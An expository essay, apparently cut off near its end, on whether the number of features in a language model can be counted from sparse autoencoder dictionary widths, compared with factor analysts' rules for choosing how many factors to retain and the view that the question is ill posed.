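# How many features does a model have, and is the question well posed?

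## What is being counted when a model's features are counted?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained neural networks. They usually describe a network's internal activity in terms of features, which are properties such as "this text is in French" or "this passage mentions a dog" that they suppose the network represents internally. Since 2023, a standard tool for finding features has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the internal activity of the first. An SAE produces a list of features, so reports on SAEs include a count. The best-known counts, both from 2024, are up to 34 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and 16 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.

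In each case the researchers chose the length of the list before training began, so those numbers are mostly not measurements of the two models. Whether a better procedure could measure the number of features depends first on what a feature is, and researchers use the word for at least three different things. Psychologists had already run into a similar difficulty with factor analysis, a statistical method about a century old that explains people's scores on many tests by a smaller number of unobserved variables. The data alone don't determine how many variables there are or what they are.

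### Directions and superposition

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. The length of this list is the layer's dimension, which ranges from a few hundred in small models to several thousand in large ones. One can picture the vector as an arrow in a space with one axis for each number.

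In the simplest arrangement, each axis would correspond to one feature, so a single number (a neuron's activation, in many layers) would represent one property of the text. Some neurons behave like this, but many don't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

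Researchers therefore look for features along directions that are not aligned with the axes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, expressed this idea as a sum. Feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$, and when several features are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the activation vector is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \ldots$. Only the last step, from features to vector, has to be linear, so deciding whether a text is sarcastic may still take a very complicated function of the words.

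If feature directions had to be perpendicular, the count would have an easy ceiling, since a space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition removes that ceiling: the network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. To show that this can happen, Elhage and colleagues built a model that squeezes five made-up features into two numbers and then rebuilds the five:

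$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Here $x$ lists the strengths of the five features, $h$ is the two-number activation vector, the columns of $W$ are the feature directions, $b$ is a constant offset, and ReLU replaces negative values by zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance of each feature. The outcome depended on sparsity, the share of inputs on which a feature is absent. When the features were always present, the trained model gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four features, in two pairs, with the two directions in each pair opposite to each other. At 90% it represented all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

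If each direction in the pentagon has length 1, a feature at strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction, because neighbours are 72 degrees apart and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. This is called interference. A slightly negative $b$, followed by the ReLU, removes a stray 0.31, so interference causes little trouble when only one feature is present. But if two features that are not neighbours occur together, their arrows add up to an arrow of length 0.62 that points exactly along the absent feature between them. The reading is then 0.62 for the absent feature and 0.19 for each of the two present ones. The scheme is worthwhile only if such coincidences are rare, so the number of features that fit depends on sparsity.

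The toy model can have two, four or five features with the same architecture, depending on the data. The experimenters can tell which because they made up the features and can inspect $W$. Nobody has the list of features or the matrix for a language model. Elhage and colleagues were also unsure how far their results carry over to real networks.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE works on the problem from the other end. It starts from activation vectors whose features nobody knows and produces a list of candidate directions. Its encoder computes one number for every entry in the list,

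$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad i = 1, \ldots, F$$

and its decoder adds up the directions in those proportions:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector $\mathbf{x}$ is the original, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the rebuilt version, $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a set of detection weights, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction, and $b_i$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are offsets. A latent is one entry in the list, meaning a direction together with the rule for when it is active. The number $F$ is the dictionary width. The residual, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, is what the decoder fails to rebuild.

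For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, chose the weights that minimise this loss, averaged over many tokens:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} \|\mathbf{d}_i\|\, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over the $n$ numbers in the activation vector. The second term penalizes activity, so that training finds solutions in which nearly all latents are zero for any given token. $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The penalty includes the length of each direction, $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$, because training could otherwise lower it without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions to match.

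L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, which have as many as 34 million latents, it stayed below 300 per token. The loss above controls L0 only indirectly, through $\lambda$. Later designs let the researcher choose it directly. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, first posted in 2024) drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ most active latents for each token, setting the rest to zero. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) gives each latent its own threshold and penalises departures from a target L0 between 10 and 150.

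The number of active features depends on the unit of text over which they are counted. L0 is the number of latents active per token, so the total grows quickly over a whole text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) points out that an SAE reading one token at a time, with an L0 of 100, leaves 100,000 activations to interpret for a 1,000-token reply. Anthropic's experimental alternative averages the vectors over the whole reply before decomposing them, which leaves 100.

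Papers differ in what they call a feature. Templeton and colleagues use the word for the units of the SAE, so their figure of 34 million features is a count of those units. McDougall and colleagues call the learned directions "latents", to distinguish them from the conceptual features that the language model is supposed to represent. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, make the distinction in their notation. They assume that every activation vector is a sparse sum of unknown "network features", $n_{\text{gt}}$ of them, and they train a dictionary of $n_{\text{feat}}$ "dictionary features", hoping that each network feature will closely match one of these. The researcher chooses $n_{\text{feat}}$, and the training procedure does not measure $n_{\text{gt}}$.

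### Where the published numbers come from

The three dictionaries used for Claude 3 Sonnet had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. All three decompose the same layer, halfway through the model. Bricken and colleagues had already fitted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents to a single layer of 512 neurons.

The number of latents that ever activate is a result of training, not a setting the researcher chooses. Latents that never activate are called dead. Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both count a latent as dead if it stays at zero over 10 million tokens, so their figures are directly comparable.

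| Model | Dictionary width | Share dead | Latents left (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

Claude 3 Sonnet has twice as many features as GPT-4 when counted by width, but GPT-4 has more when only live latents are counted. Neither ranking can be read as a fact about the two models, because the share of dead latents depends heavily on training technique. Gao and colleagues started the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and added a loss term that draws dead latents back into use. Without such measures, they saw up to 90% of latents dead. The teams also worked at different depths, halfway through the network for Claude 3 Sonnet and five sixths of the way for GPT-4. The number of live latents also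 depends on the choice to sample 10 million tokens, since a latent for something that turns up once in 100 million tokens will usually look dead on a sample that size.

The count still depends on the dictionary's width after dead latents are excluded. The widest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary was 32 times as wide as the narrowest and had 11 times as many live latents. *ELROND* (2026), a study of image-generating diffusion models, offers a cleaner comparison because it holds the data and the L0 fixed. Its SAEs decomposed 50,000 gradients, rather than activations, for the single concept "monster". At a width of 2,048, 1,497 latents activated at least once; at 65,536, 9,228 did, so a 32-fold increase in width gave about six times as many live latents. Over these ranges, the live count rises with the width, but more slowly.

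Most of the dictionaries that research groups have described since 2024 are narrower, and the rules behind their widths are plain to see:

- *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets the width at four times the dimension of the layer, which gives 2,048 latents for the small model Pythia-70M and 32,768 for Llama-3.1-70B.
- *Qwen-Scope* (2026) multiplies the dimension by 16, and for two models by 64 as well. Two of its models, one with 1.7 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, happen to share a dimension of 2,048, so each gets a dictionary of about 32,000 latents. The larger model also gets one of about 128,000.
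- Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025, covers five models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and offers the same menu for each, from about 16,000 latents to about a million. Taken as a feature count, that would make the largest model exactly as rich as one a hundredth of its size.

The largest recent figure is 30 million, for the dictionary that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. It can't be compared directly with 34 million at one layer, because it is a total over all the model's layers, from a related tool called a cross-layer transcoder. Such a total can simply be the number of layers times the number of latents per layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, works with 425,984 latents, which is 26 layers times 16,384. Larger models also don't reliably come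 with larger published counts. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes an SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, and gives the amount of training data (3 billion activations) but not the SAE's width.

Specialists don't treat dictionary widths as feature counts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data with known features, recommends a dictionary with fewer entries than the data has features, because it assumes that SAEs for language models are always narrower than the unknown number of true features. These width tables don't provide enough evidence for that assumption. Templeton and colleagues make the weaker claim that their own set of features is incomplete.

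Widening the dictionary until reconstruction stops improving would not be enough to count a model's features, because a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the latents correspond to features. Gao and colleagues describe a limiting case in which an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token could reconstruct every vector perfectly, by having a latent wherever a vector might fall. Such an autoencoder would have no structure worth studying. Counting features therefore still requires a definition of a feature.

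### Three things called a feature

In a dictionary for a small language model, Cunningham and colleagues found a latent, number 556, that activates almost only on apostrophes, though not on all of them. Two other latents respond to apostrophes in other settings, one in words like "I'll" and "we'll" and the other in words like "don't". When the researchers removed latent 556 from the activation vector, the model's score for "s" as the next token fell more than its score for any other token. We could count one property of the text (an apostrophe is present), at least three directions in activation space, or the variables that the network uses to predict the next token, whose number can't be determined from the dictionary alone.

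A feature can be defined as a property of the input, and Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions of this kind. If any function of the input counts as a feature, the number has no useful limit, since even 20 inputs can be sorted into two classes in over a million ways. This definition would also count "cat plus car" as a feature just as it counts "cat", although the first looks like a mixture. If only properties that humans can understand count, the number depends on human vocabulary and leaves out anything a network has discovered that people have not. They preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular, and it also makes the count depend on a hypothetical larger network of unspecified size.

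A feature can mean **a direction in activation space**. Directions form a continuum, so counting them requires a rule for when two are different enough to count separately. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, and whoever is counting chooses how close to perpendicular they must be. The latents of an SAE are estimates of such directions. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are composed of features at all, or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They took no position, although they thought that finding similar features in separately trained models supported the first view.

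**A variable the network computes with.** Here a feature is something that later layers use in their computations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* notes that latents are often treated as features of this kind. This can be a mistake, because a feature may be well described in words without the network using it, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They grade claims about features on a six-level scale, from presence in the activation vector to an explanation of the computation. The upper levels require an intervention like the removal of latent 556. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues go further and replace parts of the model with more interpretable ones, so that they can follow individual steps of a computation from one latent to the next.

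Counts of the third kind can be far smaller than the dictionary. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares pairs of inputs, one clean and one corrupted, and scores each latent by its contribution to the difference in output. Only latents that change between the two inputs can contribute, and there are about 10,700 to 31,100 of these per example, or 2.5% to 7.3% of the dictionary's 425,984 latents. Other examples involve other latents, so these counts do not give the number of variables in the model.

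The three counts would agree if each property had one direction and the network used each direction as one variable. The apostrophe latents are a small reason to doubt that this is so, and wider dictionaries give many more by replacing a broad latent with several specific ones.

### The common factor model

Factor analysts have a standard equation for explaining many observed numbers by unobserved ones. Suppose a psychologist gives people $p$ tests. The common factor model, in the form that Preacher, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing the Optimal Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, use, is

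$$\mathbf{x} = \Lambda\boldsymbol{\xi} + \boldsymbol{\delta}$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ holds one person's $p$ scores and $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ that person's values on $m$ unobserved factors, such as verbal or spatial ability. The matrix $\Lambda$ contains the loadings, which are the weights linking factors to tests, and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the unique part, whatever in each score the common factors do not explain.

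Nobody observes $\boldsymbol{\xi}$, so the psychologist works from the covariances among the tests. The model assumes that the unique parts are uncorrelated with the factors and with one another. It follows that

$$\Sigma = \Lambda\Phi\Lambda' + \Psi$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the tests, $\Phi$ that of the factors, and $\Psi$ a diagonal matrix of unique variances. Because $\Psi$ is diagonal, any covariance between two different tests must come through the factors. For example, if vocabulary loads 0.8 on a verbal factor and reading loads 0.7, with everything scaled to variance 1 and no other factor involved, the model implies a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 between them. The unique variances are then 0.36 and 0.51.

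| | Common factor model | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | $\mathbf{x} = \Lambda\boldsymbol{\xi} + \boldsymbol{\delta}$ | $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \text{residual}$ |
| One observation | a person's scores on $p$ tests | a token's activation vector of $n$ numbers |
| Unobserved quantities | $m$ factors | $F$ latents |
| Usual number | $m$ well below $p$ | $F$ well above $n$ |
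| Values on one observation | nearly all nonzero, of either sign | nearly all zero, none negative |
| Leftover part | uncorrelated across tests, by assumption | no such assumption; training makes it small |
| Fitted to | covariances | the vectors themselves |

Factor analysis and sparse autoencoders both express an observed vector as a weighted sum of unobserved variables, plus a remainder. Factor loadings correspond to decoder directions, and factor values correspond to latent activations.

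Factor analysis uses fewer factors than tests, though, while an SAE has more latents than dimensions. Six tests supply only 21 distinct variances and covariances, and a model with three uncorrelated factors already uses up all of them, so a factor analyst has to keep $m$ small whatever the mind is like. (Preacher and colleagues cite the psychologist Raymond Cattell for the view that the correct number, if there is one, is much larger than the number of tests.) In an SAE, the activation vector and the directions don't determine the latents' activities, because infinitely many combinations of latents add up to the same vector. Bricken and colleagues stress that only sparsity makes the problem solvable, because it singles out combinations with few active terms. An SAE therefore relies on sparsity to narrow the possible solutions, as factor analysis relies on having few factors.

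That assumption holds only roughly. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines latents that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens and argues that they are not mere artefacts of training. Such latents behave more like factors, which take some value for every person. Gao and colleagues also found that all latents become dense once L0 approaches the layer's dimension.

Factors and SAE latents also differ in sign. A factor for verbal ability is negative for a person who is below average, whereas a latent for French text is either positive or zero. A factor analyst can replace the factors with mixtures of them without changing the fit, and usually picks the mixtures that are easiest to interpret. Sparse, non-negative latents can't be mixed as freely, which is a reason to hope that SAEs avoid some of the ambiguity of factor analysis.

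A factor analyst must choose the number of factors, $m$, before fitting, just as an SAE researcher must choose the number of features, $F$. Preacher and colleagues say that choosing $m$ is probably "the most critical subjective decision in factor analysis".

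## How did factor analysts decide how many factors to keep, and did they believe in a true number?

Factor analysts have more than a dozen procedures for choosing $m$, the number of factors. They call them retention rules because an analyst usually extracts more candidate factors than necessary and then decides which to retain. Different rules often give different numbers for the same data, and several prominent factor analysts doubted that a true number existed.

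### Rules that start from the correlations

The simplest rules use only the correlations among the tests. Suppose every test has variance 1. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person, among sums whose squared weights add up to 1. The second varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on, until there are as many components as tests. The variances of the components are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, and for $p$ tests they add up to $p$. If no two tests were correlated, every eigenvalue would be 1. A strong common factor makes the first eigenvalue large, so the rest must be smaller on average.

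A component differs slightly from a factor because it also includes some of the variance unique to single tests. Analysts still mostly count components and use that count as the number of factors.

Henry Kaiser's 1960 rule is to keep every component whose eigenvalue exceeds 1. *Descriptions of the Tests for the Number of Factors* (O'Connor, 2026) explains that a component with an eigenvalue of 1 accounts for only as much variance as a single test, so keeping weaker ones would defeat the purpose of the analysis. The rule keeps a component with an eigenvalue of 1.01 but drops one with an eigenvalue of 0.999, even though they account for nearly the same variance.

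Sampling error is a bigger problem. In a finite sample, even unrelated tests correlate slightly by chance, which pushes the eigenvalues away from 1. The eigenvalues always average 1, so about half of them will end up above it, as McArdle (2016) points out in a commentary on the rule's main rival. Kaiser's rule would therefore keep about 30 factors from 60 columns of random numbers. McArdle quotes the psychologist William Revelle calling it the worst rule there is. The rule goes back to a proof by Louis Guttman that applies only to whole populations, where there is no sampling error. McArdle describes Guttman's result as a lower bound on the number of factors, while O'Connor describes the rule as originally an upper bound on the number of components to keep, so neither account treats it as a way to get the exact number.

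John Horn proposed a competing method, parallel analysis, in 1965. The analyst generates many sets of random numbers with as many people and tests as the real data, and computes the eigenvalues of each set. The average of the largest eigenvalues from the random sets is the threshold for the largest real eigenvalue, the average of the second largest is the threshold for the second, and so on. The analyst keeps factors until a real eigenvalue does not exceed its threshold. Many analysts now use the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues instead of the average. In Horn's example, which had 65 variables and 297 people, Kaiser's rule gave 16 factors and parallel analysis gave 9.

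In Raymond Cattell's 1966 scree test, the analyst plots the eigenvalues in descending order, judges by eye where the steep slope turns into a gentle one, and keeps the factors before that elbow.

Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers, for six measurements:

| Position | Eigenvalue, real data | Eigenvalue, random data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
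| 4 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Kaiser's rule keeps two factors, since two eigenvalues, 2.30 and 1.10, exceed 1. Parallel analysis keeps one, because the second eigenvalue, 1.10, is less than the 1.17 that random data would produce. The scree test also suggests one, since the eigenvalues fall by 1.20 after the first and by at most 0.20 at each later step. Kaiser's rule would also keep three factors from the random column, although that column contains no real factors.

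Parallel analysis could give two factors instead of one if the researcher tested more people. Chance correlations shrink as the sample grows, so the random eigenvalues move towards 1. With enough people, the second threshold might be 1.02. If the real eigenvalues stayed the same, parallel analysis would then keep two factors, like Kaiser's rule. Parallel analysis gives the number of factors that can be told apart from noise in a sample of a certain size, which can be lower than the number in the population.

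In Wayne Velicer's minimum average partial test (MAP), from 1976, the analyst removes components from the data one at a time, starting with the first. After each removal, the analyst computes the correlations that remain between the tests, squares them and averages the squares. Removing something that many tests share lowers the average. Once the shared part is gone, removing another component mostly takes out what is peculiar to one or two tests, and the average rises again. The analyst keeps the number of components that gave the lowest average.

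### Rules that compare fitted models

Other rules require the analyst to fit a separate factor model for each candidate value of $m$. In the sequential likelihood-ratio test, the analyst starts with a model that has no factors and tests whether the covariances it implies could be those of the population. The analyst adds a factor each time the test rejects the model, and stops at the first model it does not reject. With six measurements, the analyst can test models with at most two factors, because a three-factor model leaves no degrees of freedom.

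The test's hypothesis is that the model is exactly right. If no small model is exactly right, the test will reject them all when the sample is large enough, and the number of factors kept will rise with sample size. But simulations have not shown a consistent bias. O'Connor's guide lists four studies in which the test kept too few factors and three in which it kept too many.

Information criteria replace the test with a score. The analyst chooses the $m$ with the lowest value of

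$$-2\ln L_m + a\,q_m$$

where $L_m$ is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting model with $m$ factors, and $q_m$ is the number of free parameters in that model. Adding factors always improves the first term, and the second term is a charge for doing so. In Akaike's information criterion (AIC), $a$ is 2. In the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), it is $\ln N$, where $N$ is the number of people, so BIC charges more in any sample of eight or more.

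A further option is to measure the misfit that a model would have in the whole population, for each degree of freedom. The usual index is the root mean square error of approximation,

$$\text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\max\left(\frac{F}{df} - \frac{1}{N-1},\ 0\right)}$$

where $F$ is the misfit in the sample and $df$ the degrees of freedom. Preacher and colleagues keep the smallest number of factors for which RMSEA is below 0.05. In a more lenient version, they require only the lower end of its 90% confidence interval to be below 0.05.

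Finally, the analyst can fit each model to one group of people and see how well it predicts another group's data. *Estimating the number of factors in exploratory factor analysis* (2024) bases a retention rule on this prediction error. In its simulations, the method did slightly better than parallel analysis, AIC, BIC and RMSEA, and of the best methods it was the most robust to changes in the true model.

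Preacher and colleagues tried several of these rules on a questionnaire about personal values that Colorado high school students completed in 1969. Its 30 items were designed to measure how much people value three things: academic achievement, social love and independence. The researchers fitted models with two to ten factors to the answers of 212 students and checked the models' predictions against the answers of another 213.

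| Rule | Number of factors |
|---|---|
| BIC | 3 |
| RMSEA, lower end of interval | 4 |
| RMSEA | 5 |
| Best prediction of the other students | 7 |
| AIC | 8 |

AIC and BIC give different counts only because they penalise parameters differently. Moving from three factors to eight adds 125 parameters and lowers $-2\ln L$ by about 336. The AIC penalty is 2 per parameter, or 250 in total, so AIC is lower with eight factors. The BIC penalty is $\ln 212$, or about 5.4, per parameter, which comes to about 670, so BIC is lower with three. Preacher and colleagues say that the lower end of the RMSEA interval also favours three, in line with the questionnaire's design. In their table it is 0.051 for three factors and first drops below the conventional cutoff of 0.05 at four, so the choice between three and four depends on a difference of about 0.001.

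### How researchers deal with the disagreement

Recent studies have had the same difficulty and resolved it in different ways. *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics* (2026) analyses software measurements, such as the size of a unit of code and how much it depends on other units. Parallel analysis gave 22 factors, Kaiser's rule gave 8, and the scree plot could be read as 2 or 8. Theory predicted 5. The researchers rejected 22 and started from 8, which they considered the largest reasonable number.

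They note that the rules can overestimate the number of factors in very large data sets like theirs. Some versions of parallel analysis use only the variance that measurements share. As the sample grows, the thresholds in these versions fall towards zero, rather than towards 1 as in the example above. Very weak factors can then pass, which may be why parallel analysis gave a higher number than Kaiser's rule.

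Researchers who choose a rule in advance don't always keep the number of factors it gives. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a personality questionnaire for language models whose developers had specified parallel analysis before they saw the data. That method gave 19 factors, mostly small ones that reflected the method of measurement. The developers then compared solutions with five to nine factors on fit, replicability and interpretability, chose five, and listed this as a departure from their plan.

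The software package *semanticfa* (2026) applies several rules for choosing the number of factors and reports the most frequent answer, settling ties in favour of the smaller number. It analyses the wording of questionnaire items, which a language model has turned into lists of numbers, so it needs no respondents. In its worked example, two of the five rules gave five factors, two gave six and one gave two, so the package reported five.

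The set of items can also change during the analysis. In *Professional issues in maternal mental health scale (PIMMHS)*, parallel analysis gave three factors, BIC two and MAP one. The researchers fitted three factors and found that two items belonged to none of them and a third item formed a factor by itself. They dropped all three items and ended with two factors.

All these decisions are defensible, but each relies on a theory, a judgement about which factors make sense, or a convention for breaking ties, none of which is part of the rule.

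### Simulations and what "correct" means in them

To find out which rule is best, methodologists test the rules on simulated data, for which they know the correct number of factors because they set it themselves. They choose the number of factors and a matrix of loadings, generate scores for simulated people, apply each rule and count how often it returns the number they chose. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, for example, always used three factors, drew samples of 100 or 1,000 people, tried nine rules and scored a rule as correct when it returned three.

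By this standard, parallel analysis does well and Kaiser's rule does badly. *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches* reports simulations with 200 people and four factors. Kaiser's rule gave too many factors when applied to principal components and tended to give too few when applied to common factors. The scree test gave four in most cases, but its estimates varied widely between samples. Parallel analysis varied less and estimated the number very well, especially with principal components.

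Correlated factors are harder to count. O'Connor quotes a comparison by Auerswald and Moshagen (2019) in which no rule was best for every kind of model. Parallel analysis was accurate even in small samples when there was one factor or the factors were uncorrelated, but the likelihood-ratio test and a method that simulates data with a known number of factors did better when the factors were correlated. Auerswald and Moshagen suggest combining the likelihood-ratio test with another rule, because the number was almost always right when the two agreed. If they disagree, the factors are probably hard to detect, and the researcher needs at least 500 people.

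Another approach is to train a model on simulated data to choose the number of factors. Goretzko and Ruscio (2023), in *The comparison data forest*, report that this kind of method has been more accurate than earlier criteria under many common conditions. Guo and Qin (2026), in *Factor retention in exploratory factor analysis based on LSTM*, trained a neural network that reached an accuracy of 0.847. The rule such a model learns depends on the definition of a factor used to simulate the data.

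Choosing the number of factors is still difficult for complicated models. *Bayesian integrative factor analysis methods, with application in nutrition and genomics data* (2025) compares methods for analysing several data sets together, and none found the right number in all of its scenarios. In the simplest scenario, with four factors common to all the data sets, one method returned 4.1 on average and another 3.1, while three others returned six in all 50 simulated data sets. *Evaluating Factor Retention in Large Factor Analysis Models* (June 2026), a simulation study of 15 methods, still calls the choice a methodological challenge, especially for large models.

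Weak factors can be missed even when the model is exactly right. *Graph-Guided Bayesian Factor Analysis* (2026) includes a simulation with forty factors, each weaker than the one before by a constant ratio. At the sample sizes used, the search for factors stops well before forty. The true number is forty by construction, but the data are not sufficient to recover it.

Most simulations also make the task easier than it is in practice. Bollmann, Heene and colleagues (2015), in *What can the Real World do for simulation studies*, observe that simulations usually rely on simple models with no model error, so a model with the right number of factors fits the population perfectly. Preacher and colleagues did include model error. Their simulated populations had 9, 12 or 15 tests and between one and five main factors, plus many minor factors that kept the intended model from fitting exactly. They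 drew samples of 100 to 3,000 people. AIC did well with 100 people but gave far too many factors in larger samples. The lower end of the RMSEA interval rarely gave too many at any sample size, and Preacher and colleagues recommend it for finding the approximately correct number.

That result depends partly on the design of the simulation. Preacher and colleagues scaled the model error so that the intended model had an RMSEA of exactly 0.05 in the population, which was also their threshold for stopping. The lower end of a 90% interval should then fall below the threshold at the intended number of factors in about 95% of samples. With a different amount of error, the rule could stop too early or too late.

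RMSEA does much worse with another kind of error. *The Poor Fit of Model Fit for Selecting Number of Factors* simulates 1,000 people answering a two-factor questionnaire about positive and negative feelings, in which some pairs of items also share something that the factors don't explain. RMSEA and all but one of the other fit indices led to too many factors, and the paper advises against using such indices to choose the number of factors when developing a questionnaire.

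Whether three factors would be too many in that case depends on what counts as a factor. If two items about nervousness correlate more strongly than the two main factors imply, something else influences both of them. The simulators treated this as error, but an analyst could equally call it a small third factor. Simulation can't settle the question, because the simulator has to decide what counts as a factor before generating the data.

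### "Ill posed"

Preacher and colleagues think the question is flawed because a correct number of factors can exist only if some factor model describes the population perfectly. They cite a long list of methodologists who don't believe any model does. Relationships between factors and answers are rarely linear, and loadings are rarely the same for everyone. The process that produces people's answers is probably too complex for any finite model, and it may have changed by the time anyone has recorded the data.

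Even if one accepts the factor model, the true number of factors may be very large. Cattell expected far more factors than tests, and Lloyd Humphreys (1964) thought the correct number was probably infinite. People's scores on a vocabulary test, for example, depend on what they have read, where they grew up, how they slept and countless other things, many of which also slightly affect their scores on other tests. Cattell concluded that analysts should ask how many factors are worth keeping. His scree test fits this view, since the eigenvalues after the elbow are small but need not be noise.

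A less radical position is that a finite true number exists but psychologists can't discover it with finite samples and simplified models. Another is that it doesn't matter whether it exists, because models are meant to describe and predict. Preacher and colleagues don't choose between these views. They conclude that looking for a number is worthwhile, but that "the problem as it is usually stated is ill posed". In their view, a researcher should look for the best number of factors for a stated purpose.

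To separate the purposes, they use a framework that Robert Cudeck and Susan Henly published in 1991. Imagine fitting a model with $m$ factors to the entire population. It would still be somewhat wrong, and the remaining misfit is the error of approximation. In practice the researcher has only a sample, so the estimated loadings differ from those that would be best for the population, and this adds an error of estimation. The total is roughly the sum of the two:

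$$\text{overall error} \approx \text{approximation error} + \text{estimation error}$$

Adding a factor reduces the approximation error, because a more flexible model can come closer to the population. It also increases the estimation error, because the same data have to determine more loadings. A larger sample reduces only the estimation error. In the following invented example, each factor adds an estimation error of 0.1 with 100 people, 0.01 with 1,000 and 0.001 with 10,000.

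| Factors | Approximation error | Overall, 100 people | Overall, 1,000 people | Overall, 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.510 | 0.501 |
| 2 | 0.200 | **0.400** | 0.220 | 0.202 |
| 3 | 0.130 | 0.430 | **0.160** | 0.133 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.525 | 0.165 | **0.129** |

The population is the same in every column, but the number of factors with the lowest overall error (in bold) rises from two to three to four.

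Preacher and colleagues use the two kinds of error to define two goals. A researcher who wants to get as close as possible to the truth should look for a small approximation error. Since this error never rises as factors are added, the researcher should stop at a number that fits reasonably well, where one fewer factor would fit substantially worse and one more would not fit substantially better. In the table, this rule suggests three factors. A researcher who wants a model that will hold up in new samples should minimise the overall error, and the best number depends on how many people are in the sample.

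Their second simulation shows how much the two answers can differ. They fitted models to one sample and tested them on another from the same population. With 100 people, the model that predicted best usually had about as many factors as they had intended. With larger samples it had more, sometimes many more, because there was enough data to estimate the minor factors too. They say that for extremely large samples, a model that simply reproduces every covariance would predict best. AIC came closest to picking the best predictor, so its tendency to add factors in large samples, which critics have faulted, is appropriate when the goal is prediction.

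When the two goals lead to different numbers, Preacher and colleagues prefer the model that predicts better, as long as it fits acceptably and its factors can be interpreted. They also advise using several rules together. This leaves much to judgement, because "substantially worse" and "can be interpreted" have no fixed meaning. But once a researcher has stated a goal, the choice of number can be right or wrong for that goal.

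Personality psychologists have disagreed about how many factors there are. Hans Eysenck gave a 1991 article the subtitle "16, 5, or 3?", and a more recent dispute is between five and six. The five-factor model has openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The HEXACO model of Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee has a sixth factor, honesty-humility, which contrasts sincere and modest people with manipulative and greedy ones. Some five-factor questionnaires treat modesty and straightforwardness as parts of agreeableness, so the models differ partly in how they divide the same traits, which is a question of rotation as well as number.

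If the goal is closeness to the truth, supporters of six factors need to show that five fit clearly worse and that seven fit hardly any better. If the goal is replication, they need to show that six factors estimated in one group of people predict another group's answers better than five do. Six factors could pass the second test but fail the first, particularly in a large sample, where even minor factors improve prediction. Supporters of five and supporters of six could then both be right about the same data if they had different goals.

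### A true number by definition

Econometricians have been more optimistic about finding a true number of factors. They use factor models for data such as the monthly returns of many stocks, which tend to rise and fall together because of a few common influences. In *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models*, Bai and Ng (2002) treat the number of these influences as a definite quantity and show how to estimate it.

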